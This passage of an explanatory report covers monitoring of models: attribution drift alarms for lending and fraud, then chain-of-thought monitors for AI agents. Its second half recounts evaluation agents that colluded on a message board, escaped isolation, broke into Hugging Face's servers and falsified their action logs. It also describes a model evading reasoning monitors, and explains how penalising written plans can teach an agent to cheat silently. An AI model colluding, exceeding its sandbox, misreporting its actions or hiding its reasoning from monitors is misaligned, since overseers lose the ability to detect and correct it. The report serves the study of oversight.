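| B, A, C, D | 0.95 | No |
| B, C, A, D | 0.91 | No |
| B, C, D, A | 0.89 | Yes |
| D, C, B, A | 0.75 | Yes |

The most important feature, A, can fall to third place without setting off the alarm. Of the 23 possible changes to the order, 8 don't trigger it, including every one that leaves A first. Yet if A is credit utilisation and B is payment history, a swap between them could change the main reason given to many refused customers. A lender that has to give reasons should also track how often each one is the main reason, and set a separate alarm for changes in that.

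The score also ignores the size of the live attributions, except where size affects their order. If they became 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and the tied features kept their old order, A would lose a third of its influence but the score would still be 1.

Despite these weaknesses, the score rightly changes little when features with nearly equal attributions switch order, which often happens through random variation. If the baseline attributions had been 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, a complete reversal would still score 0.98. But AWS gives no reason for choosing 0.90 as the threshold, and a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. For a model with only two features, at 0.60 and 0.40, even a swap scores 0.91, so the alarm could never go off.

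### False alarms, missed changes and delay

Monitoring requires explanations that stay steady under noise but respond to real change. An operator can test this by measuring how often the alarm sounds when nothing important has changed, how many important changes it misses, and how long it takes to detect the rest.

The first source of noise is the explanation method. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, rejected LIME for monitoring because they could not have distinguished LIME's sampling noise from drift. They instead used a version of SHAP for tree-based models, which gives steadier results.

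The choice of cases also adds noise. Suppose the attributions for A and B vary between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a window of 100 cases, each average has a standard error of 0.05, and if the two vary independently, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.07. A's true average is 0.10 higher, so B will rank above A by chance in about 8 percent of windows. With 2,500 cases this almost never happens, but a lender with 100 applications a day needs 25 days to collect them. A card company may have enough payments within minutes. A 24-hour window can therefore be far too short for the lender's model and longer than necessary for the card company's. Explaining only a sample of cases to save money adds more noise.

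Giving each feature its own alarm makes false alarms more likely overall. If each of 20 features has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, independently of the others, at least one alarm will sound on 18 percent of days. Requiring the same feature to cross its threshold two days running reduces this to about 0.2 percent, if the noise is also independent from day to day. However, this rule delays detection by at least one day and misses faults that last only one day.

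With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied a large public data set of payments and divided the latest 40 percent into four consecutive windows of 59,054 payments each. In each window, 54 to 70 percent of the features had changed significantly, but the average distance from the training data, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was below 0.002. Google's default threshold for inputs, which uses the same kind of measure for numerical features, is 0.3. An alarm based on significance would therefore have gone off in every window, while one based on Google's default might never have gone off.

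An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by replaying data from a past period in which outcomes and reasons stayed normal. It can estimate missed changes and detection delay by inserting faults into recorded data, for example by deleting income for a third of applicants from a certain date. Some of these faults should be gradual, because an alarm that compares each week with the previous one may miss a slow change that comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal.

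### Explanation shift

An operator can also use the whole distribution of attributions instead of their averages. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate Shapley values for a set of ordinary cases and a set of new ones, then train a simple classifier to tell which set each case's attributions came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the new cases affect the model in the same way as the ordinary ones. If it does better, its coefficients show which features' attributions differ.

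Mougan and colleagues argue that a shift in a model's predictions always shows up in its attributions, because different predictions give Shapley values with different totals. Attributions can also shift when the distribution of predictions stays the same. In one example, a model adds two features. In training, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data these ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but each feature's attributions have changed. Similarly, a lender's approval rate could stay the same while the reasons for rejecting applicants change, and monitoring only the predictions would miss this.

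Attributions can also reveal changes that tests of single features miss. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two features and then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Neither feature's distribution changed, and a standard test on 50,000 cases found no difference in either (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the attributions found a difference, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. In another experiment, they shifted a feature that had no relation to the outcome. The input test flagged the shift, but the attributions and predictions did not change, so monitoring the attributions would have avoided a false alarm.

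However, simpler tests could detect much of this. In Mougan and colleagues' own comparison, a test of several inputs together also detected the changed correlation, and a test of the model's predictions gave the right result in both cases. They claim that their method is more sensitive than the prediction test and can identify the features responsible. Greater sensitivity helps only if the operator wants to be alerted to smaller changes.

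They also tried the method on census data, using a model trained on 2014 California data to predict who commuted for more than 20 minutes. The attributions for California in 2018 differed least from the originals, and those for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly for citizenship status. This result is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model had become less accurate in Puerto Rico.

The method can't answer that question, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't use the true outcomes. If fraudsters start making payments that look ordinary, the relationship between payments and fraud changes, but the inputs, predictions and attributions may all stay the same.

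Taly and Sato give an extreme example of a change that attribution monitoring misses. The right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two features is present, but the second feature was always absent in training, so the model learned to use only the first. The model is always right until the second feature starts appearing in every input, and then it is always wrong. The second feature's attribution is zero throughout, so attribution monitoring doesn't detect the change. An ordinary input test would have caught it, which is a good reason to run both.

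*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) tests for changes in the model's risk (its expected error) and traces them to features. This avoids alarms about harmless drift. But an operator can't measure error until outcomes are known, which for loans may be too late to prevent many bad decisions.

### Steady rankings from failing models

Zafar and colleagues tested whether the ranking of features by average SHAP value reveals drift. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five data sets, added noise to the test data and compared the rankings before and after. The table shows four of their results.

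| Data and model | AUC before and after | Five most important features |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, random forest | 0.95 to 0.85 | Same features, same order |
| Consumer spending, boosted trees | 0.85 to 0.79 | Same features, same order |
| German credit, boosted trees | 0.72 to 0.68 | One replaced, only one still in its place |
| Consumer spending, random forest | 0.87 to 0.87 | Same features, same order |

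In the first two cases, the model got much worse but the top features kept their ranks, so Amazon's score would almost certainly have stayed above 0.90. In the German credit data, accuracy fell less, but nearly all the features changed rank. The size of a ranking change is therefore a poor indicator of how serious the problem is.

This result doesn't contradict Mougan and colleagues, who use every attribution for every case, because two sets of attributions can give the same ranking and still be easy for a classifier to tell apart. It is mainly evidence against alarms that use only the ranking.

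In another experiment, Zafar and colleagues added drift to age and race in COMPAS records, which concern people's risk of reoffending. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points in both the protected and the privileged group, but the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend rose from 38 to 70 percent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 percent in the privileged group. Age was not among the five highest attributions before or after the drift, so a monitor that tracked only those five would have missed the source of the harm. Detecting the harm directly requires error rates for each group, which again can't be calculated until outcomes are known.

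They solve this by raising an alarm if any one of several tests finds a change. Besides SHAP rankings, they use a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence, and a small decision tree fitted to imitate the model. The tree's leading features changed far more readily than the SHAP rankings.

The combined alarm sounded in all 22 tabulated tests, but every test contained drift, so an alarm that sounded every day would have done just as well. In some tests, such as the last one in the table, accuracy had barely changed, so many operators would count the alarm as false. Zafar and colleagues accept that their approach risks more false alarms and still needs testing on data without drift. Their results are good evidence that SHAP rankings miss changes, but until that testing is done, they are weak evidence that the alternative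 is usable.

### Explanations of a fraud model over time

An alarm also depends on the explanations staying accurate as the data change. Ozechi tested this with an isolation forest, a model that flags a payment as unusual if a series of random splits quickly separates it from the other payments. The explanation method scores each feature by its role in those splits. To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five highest-scoring features with their typical training values and recorded how much the model's anomaly score changed.

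For a model that Ozechi never retrained, the average change fell from 3.5 percent in the first window to 3.2 percent in the fourth, a relative drop of 9 percent. The feature rankings stayed fairly steady, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows. Ozechi concludes that explanations lose faithfulness under drift even when their structure looks stable, and that operators should monitor faithfulness separately.

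The fall may have another cause. Over the same period, importance spread over more features, and the top five features' share of all attributions went from 18 to 17 percent. If the model really did depend slightly less on any five features, replacing them would have less effect even if the explanation were perfectly faithful. The model's fraud detection also fell much faster than this measure. Its F1 score, which combines missed fraud and false alarms, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. As Ozechi notes, the study therefore does not show explanations failing while detection stayed good.

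Ozechi took the features listed in the original model's explanations and replaced them in the inputs of retrained models. The retrained models' scores changed 72 to 77 percent as much as when Ozechi replaced the features listed in their own explanations. Replacing random features had far less effect. Old explanations therefore still identify features that matter, but a bank that retrains its fraud model should recalculate both the explanations and the alarm's baseline so that the alarm doesn't compare the new model with the old one.

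The study covers one data set, one kind of model and one explanation method. The model used 376 features, and an explanation listing only the top five would have shown an analyst less than a fifth of the total attribution.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

Fraud models also raise alerts about individual payments, and analysts often have to decide quickly whether to block a payment. An early experiment by Jesus and colleagues, *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), tested whether explanations help. Fraud analysts reviewed real transactions in three stages. In the first, they saw only the transaction data. The second added the model's score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

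The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Comparing only the score alone and the score with explanations would have shown that explanations improved accuracy, but not that the analysts were more accurate without the model's output.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment after changing parts of the design that didn't match how analysts really work. They found no evidence that any of the three methods helped analysts do better than they did without explanations. Because such similar experiments had such different results, a bank can't safely rely on either to predict how explanations will affect its own analysts.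 It would do better to run a trial with its usual mix of payments and time limits, and to measure the money lost to fraud and the number of good customers blocked as well as the share of correct decisions.

Both experiments were done before analysts began using current language models, and neither tested attribution alarms. Explanations that don't help an analyst decide whether one payment is fraudulent could still help an engineer who is investigating drift find what has changed across thousands of payments.

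### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors treat a faulty model as a financial risk, whether or not it uses machine learning. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to check that a model's design is sound, monitor the model continually while it is in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Supervisors can revise such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should confirm which version applies before relying on the 2011 text.

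*Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, finds that supervisors' rules on model risk often require explainability only implicitly, through their requirements for documentation, validation and monitoring. Banks may struggle to meet these requirements with complex AI models, partly because explanation methods have known weaknesses. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as banks manage the resulting risks.

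An attribution alarm can support the continual monitoring that SR 11-7 described, but not the comparison of model outputs with actual outcomes, because the alarm doesn't use outcomes. Once outcomes are known, a bank can compare them with its record of alarms. Loan defaults, for example, may show that an alarm six months earlier was justified, or that the model's accuracy fell in a month without an alarm. The bank can then adjust its alarm thresholds.

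## Monitoring AI agents by reading their reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, editing files or using websites. It can do serious harm in one run, so a monitor has to judge each run separately, preferably before it ends. An attribution alarm is too slow for this because it detects changes in averages over thousands of cases. The agent's chain of thought helps because agents often write down what they are about to do and why.

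The monitor is usually another language model. It receives the agent's task, a record of the run and a description of the misconduct to look for, and it returns a verdict or a score for how suspicious the run is. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended. The paper reports that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could effectively monitor agents stronger than itself.

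OpenAI's monitor gives each problem a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest priority. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. False alarms therefore interrupt legitimate work, but missing a plan can lead to a break-in.

### Why a monitor can use an unfaithful trace

Faithfulness concerns only the agent and its reasoning trace, but monitorability also depends on the monitor that reads it, which is why OpenAI calls it a two-sided property. A better monitor can detect misconduct that a weaker one would miss in the same trace.

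Suppose a coding agent writes that it will hard-code the expected test results because the program is too slow to fix. If the real reason is that it can't find the bug, the trace is partly unfaithful, but it still reveals the cheating. Conversely, an agent could faithfully record a long argument about cryptographic code that contains a subtle error. A monitor that doesn't understand cryptography would miss it.

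In 2025, Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning traces by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

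METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, replied later that year that unfaithful reasoning can still contain enough information for monitoring. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in the trace. METR used more complicated hints that a model could exploit only by reasoning about them, and the traces nearly always showed that the model had used them.

The two results are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the misconduct. Reading an agent's reasoning is a better safeguard against elaborate attacks than against bias. Breaking into a company's servers takes many steps, and an agent will probably write some of them down. Giving a job applicant a lower score because of their name takes no planning, so the bias may not appear in the reasoning.

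*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to expect this. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has to store the intermediate results of long reasoning in its text. The argument doesn't establish how long the reasoning must be before a model has to write it down, and that length increases as models learn to do more without writing.

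### Information that reaches an agent through its tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools, such as an email search. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters. They asked 15 openly available models for their views on contested questions, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees. The models also saw evidence of the user's preference, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

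Gema and colleagues measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning stating a decision to tailor the answer:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 80 percent of those answers, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. If the reasoning states it in only 40 percent of them, unstated adoption is 30 percent, although the answers are just as biased.

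All 15 models stated the decision less often when the same text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one version of OLMo. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The exact rates depend on which language model judges the traces, but the overall pattern was the same with a second judge.

Two monitors tried to detect the tailored answers, and both did worse where models more often adopted the preference without saying so. Reading the reasoning detectably helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message. A monitor validated on chat conversations may therefore do worse on agents. But the researchers wrote the tool calls and the models only continued from there, so the gap between chat and agents may differ for agents that choose their own tools.

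### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests that measures detection directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how it works. An agent performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and a grader provides the correct answer. The questions are of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the agent's answer.
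- Process: the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to say which steps the agent took.
- Outcome: the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent's code exploits a weakness in the scoring.

The tests combine two rates into a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases that the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases that it doesn't flag)

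A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0, or 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25, so flagging more runs doesn't necessarily raise the score. In the tests, monitors generally did better when agents wrote longer reasoning, and monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

However, g-mean² gives equal weight to both rates, which doesn't suit live monitoring, where harmful runs are rare. The table shows two hypothetical monitors that each check 100,000 runs, 100 of them harmful.

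| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 90% | 81.1% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 10% | 0.1% |
| g-mean² | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| True alarms | 90 | 81 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 100 |

The metric rates them equally, but staff could investigate all of B's alarms and only a fraction of A's.

### A jury that couldn't judge the reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that evidence for faithfulness isn't evidence for monitorability, or vice versa. In one study, the model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws.

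The researchers first looked for signs that the model's internal computation matched its written analysis. They trained simple probes on the model's activations as it reread that analysis, to detect whether the text included a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes reached AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the words did about as well, so the activations may have reflected only the text the model was reading.

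They then tested whether the activations affected the answer. A probe finds a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, that indicates whether the step is present. While the model wrote new analyses, the researchers removed this signal by holding the activations at their average value along the direction. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with random directions changed 5 to 11 verdicts, so much of the effect could come from disturbing the model at all (p = 0.051). The researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases, because the rest had no readable verdict in at least one version. This is some evidence that the written step reflects something that affects the answer, but Li and colleagues don't claim it shows that the traces are faithful.

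Next, a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched a human reviewer's labels 42 percent of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched them 53 percent of the time. The jury also failed to beat this baseline on analyses by two other models.

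In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The claim is wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the copy fits. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. Overall, the two reviewers agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's kappa with either reviewer was only about 0.15.

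Accuracy is a harsh measure of the jury, because the baseline that beats it never catches a flawed analysis. If any label other than "correct" counts as an alarm, the jury caught 25 of the 28 flawed analyses by DeepSeek-14B in the published results. Its g-mean² is 0.40, compared with 0 for the baseline. But it also raised an alarm on 17 of the 31 sound analyses (55 percent), a rate that would make it unusable in operation. The rate in practice may be lower, since Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that a monitor had got wrong.

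The jury was judging whether the written analysis was right, so its failure doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful. A company that blamed the reasoning for such a failure might retrain its agent when it needed a monitor with more security expertise, or one that could run the code.

### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

In the other case study, Li and colleagues put 398 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-14B and added a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. One question asked what a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated. The model correctly chose pilgrimages to religious centres without the note, but chose the reconstruction of trade routes when the note was added. It gave the professor's answer to 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the note.

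GPT-5.4 then monitored 22 cases. The note had changed the answer in half of them. GPT-5.4 received the question, the correct answer, and the model's reasoning and final answer, and it classified all 22 cases correctly. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every answer that matched the professor's also classified all 22 correctly, so the perfect score doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

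The rule worked because the professor was always wrong. Real experts are usually right, so a model that agrees with one may have reached the same answer independently. In those cases, a monitor would need the reasoning to tell whether the model deferred to the expert, but the test included no such cases.

Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the note had its effect. They copied activations from a run without the note into a run with it, and measured how far the model's preference returned to the correct answer:

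R = (m with copied activations − m with the note) / (m without the note − m with the note)

Here m is the margin by which the model favours the correct answer over the professor's. If m is 4 without the note and −2 with it, and copying the activations raises it to 1, then R is 3/6, or 0.5. Only one of seven tests, an exploratory search, found places where copying restored more of the preference in changed cases than in unchanged ones, and follow-up tests didn't confirm the result. The influence may be spread throughout the network, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

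The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73 percent of the traces examined, but a mention doesn't show how the note affected the answer. Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links they have tested: from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. By this standard, a university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in cases like those tested, but it could not show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

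### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed what agents write when they misbehave without being told to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to break into software and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

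On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. They also got onto the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI discovered the activity only on 19 July, after a conventional security alert about unusual use of credentials. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations.

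OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's currently deployed monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable because the agents' reasoning included statements that a monitor could easily flag. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was "arguably unauthorized".

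Still, the claim comes from hindsight. The monitor OpenAI deployed after the incident isn't necessarily the one it would have used before. For its investigation, the company also improved a monitor specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. OpenAI reports no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how often false alarms would have paged the security team that week.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring reasoning offers little practical protection, because a monitor that can detect misconduct in one run may not raise useful alarms across millions. False alarms are a problem at this scale. If OpenAI ran 50,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 50 false alarms.

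But an attack by many agents gives a monitor many chances to detect it. Over 50 agents had joined the message board within hours of the first message. If a monitor had a 10 percent chance of flagging each one, and its misses were independent, it would have had a 99.5 percent chance of flagging at least one. Its misses would not be independent, since similar agents write similar things and one blind spot could cover them all. Even so, Küsters' conclusion seems too pessimistic for this incident, though it may hold for one agent acting alone.

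An alarm also helps only if someone understands it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those sightings were.

The incident also doesn't show that the reasoning was necessary. The agents posted openly about their exploits on the message board, and OpenAI found that its auto-review system, which can deny an agent's actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI doesn't say how much earlier a monitor would have raised the alarm with access to the reasoning than without it.

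### What outside investigators learned from the traces

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the external investigation covered in the section on audits. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

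The reasoning was especially useful for establishing why the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR concludes that they did so mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. From the actions alone, one might conclude that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The motive matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

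The investigators could not rerun the main model with one circumstance changed, so they couldn't test experimentally whether the stated motive drove the attack. However, many agents kept working for days after they had the correct flag, which is evidence that it did.

The evidence had other limits:

- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
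- In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.
- A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.
- OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning word for word. Their private report contained over 100, and the public version paraphrases some of the rest.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It says the report notes any other removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings. Other researchers can't check those findings without access to the transcripts.

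### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Six weeks after the incident came to light, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning. The company tested one monitor that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions, and one that saw both. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from its reasoning alone at most trace lengths, and generally harder to monitor from its reasoning and actions together. It was easier to monitor from its actions alone.

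Most of the decline occurred because Astra's reasoning is shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty, so it leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. In several tests, the decline largely disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of the same length. But in a test where a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, even its longer traces gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

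The higher score for actions reflects an improvement in some tests, where Astra's final answers mentioned influences more openly. But in another test, both models leaked confidential figures when told to, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that could help a model avoid detection.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
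|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning (OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of its reasoning detects, when OpenAI tells the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

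The maths result matters to the argument of Korbak and colleagues because the more a model can work out without writing, the less of its reasoning has to appear in the trace. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI also didn't test whether Astra can evade monitors.

Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave or avoid detection, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. In one exception, Astra's reasoning became less revealing when OpenAI merely told it about the monitor. Astra's task in that test was to attack a planted target, and a monitor with the full record still caught every successful attack. A monitor with the full record also caught every secret task that was hard enough to require written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited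 to misconduct that doesn't require written reasoning, but this category is growing.

OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol. Some of this improvement could not be real, because a monitor also raises fewer flags when misconduct is harder to detect, and Astra's full record is generally harder to monitor. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since serious misconduct, such as deleting someone's data, is usually visible in the model's actions.

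Other developers report smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic reported slightly more control over reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.1. The companies use different tests, so these statements don't show which model is easiest to monitor. The paper also proposes indicators that developers should publish.

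### Why training against the monitor can spoil the signal

Developers can also use a monitor that detects misconduct to train an agent, by penalising the agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI tried this in 2025, lowering an agent's reward for "bad thoughts", and warned that stopping these thoughts may not stop the bad behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time, while cheating always passes. But if the agent writes down its plan to cheat, the monitor catches it and the agent gets a penalty of 0.8.

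| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

An agent gains by leaving a plan to cheat out of its reasoning only if training penalizes it for writing the plan down. Under that penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but cheating without writing down the plan earns the most. Training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so it can teach the agent to stop mentioning its plans while it continues to cheat. The monitor then flags fewer problems, and the developer may think the training has worked.

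The penalty can still work if the agent can't cheat without written reasoning, because it then can't choose the last row of the table. A model like Astra, which can do much more without writing, can choose that row more often. Basing the penalty on actions is safer for the monitor, since the agent gains nothing by changing only what it writes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced more training that rewards agents for how they complete a task, including for stopping when a task is impossible. To protect the monitor, the programs that assign these rewards should not see the reasoning.

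Developers can also train on the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI found that it had done this with some models and, after investigating, concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its reasoning, yet Astra has more control over its reasoning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Avoiding such training may therefore be necessary to preserve monitorability, but it isn't enough.

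### Tests for a monitor

Before measuring how many harmful runs a monitor catches, a company should decide how many false alarms it can handle. If it has 100,000 runs a day and its staff can investigate 20 false alarms a day, the monitor can wrongly flag at most one harmless run in 5,000. The company can use ordinary harmless runs to set an alarm threshold that meets this limit, then measure what share of harmful runs the monitor catches at that threshold.

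Even if the monitor raises no false alarms, the company needs about 15,000 harmless runs to be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 5,000. The monitor in the study of the professor's note raised no false alarms in 11 unchanged cases, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 24 percent.

The harmful runs can come from planted tasks or real incidents, but not from incidents that the company used to improve the monitor. OpenAI has tuned a monitor on the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, so detecting those agents now would be little evidence that the monitor could detect the next attack. The test should also use the monitor exactly as the company runs it in operation. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor built to look for deliberate wrong answers caught nearly all of those Sol gave, while the first layer of the company's general monitoring system caught almost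 none from either model.

The company can measure what the reasoning adds by running two monitors on the same cases at the same false-alarm rate, one with the full record and one with only the actions. If the first catches 85 percent of the harmful runs and the second catches 70 percent, reading the reasoning adds 15 percentage points. A simple rule is worth testing too, because one would have matched the monitor in the study of the professor's note.

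The company should calculate this gain separately for each kind of misconduct. Actions may be enough to reveal an attack on a server, but poor work looks much the same whether the agent is incapable or holding back. The company should also report both detection rates, not just the difference. As Davies and Bearman point out, the gain can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitoring of actions has improved, and only the first is a problem.

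All of this has to be repeated for every new model, because the old model's results may not apply to it. A developer that relied on Sol's test results would have expected to catch nearly every deliberate wrong answer, but would have missed most of Astra's. Even a change in vocabulary can affect how much the monitor catches. When Sol got around a restriction in a coding test, it tended to write that it had done so. Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, and the monitor missed more of Astra's workarounds.

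Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers, should be treated the same way. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and its monitorability was lower in almost every test. A company that tests its monitor at high effort and then switches its agents to medium to save money should test the monitor again.

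## Safety reports by developers of frontier models

OpenAI published its test results in Astra's system card, which is how outsiders learned that the model was harder to monitor. Few people outside a company can repeat such tests, so outsiders have to judge from the company's reports how far to trust its monitors. Some developers, including Anthropic, also publish separate risk reports.

These reports use reasoning traces as evidence, for example to show what share of misconduct a monitor detects. Developers also search the traces for signs that the model recognised a test. In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's. When it excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring only if the models write it down when they suspect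 a test. Astra's reasoning is shorter and leaves more out, so the remaining tasks may include some that it recognised as tests without writing so.

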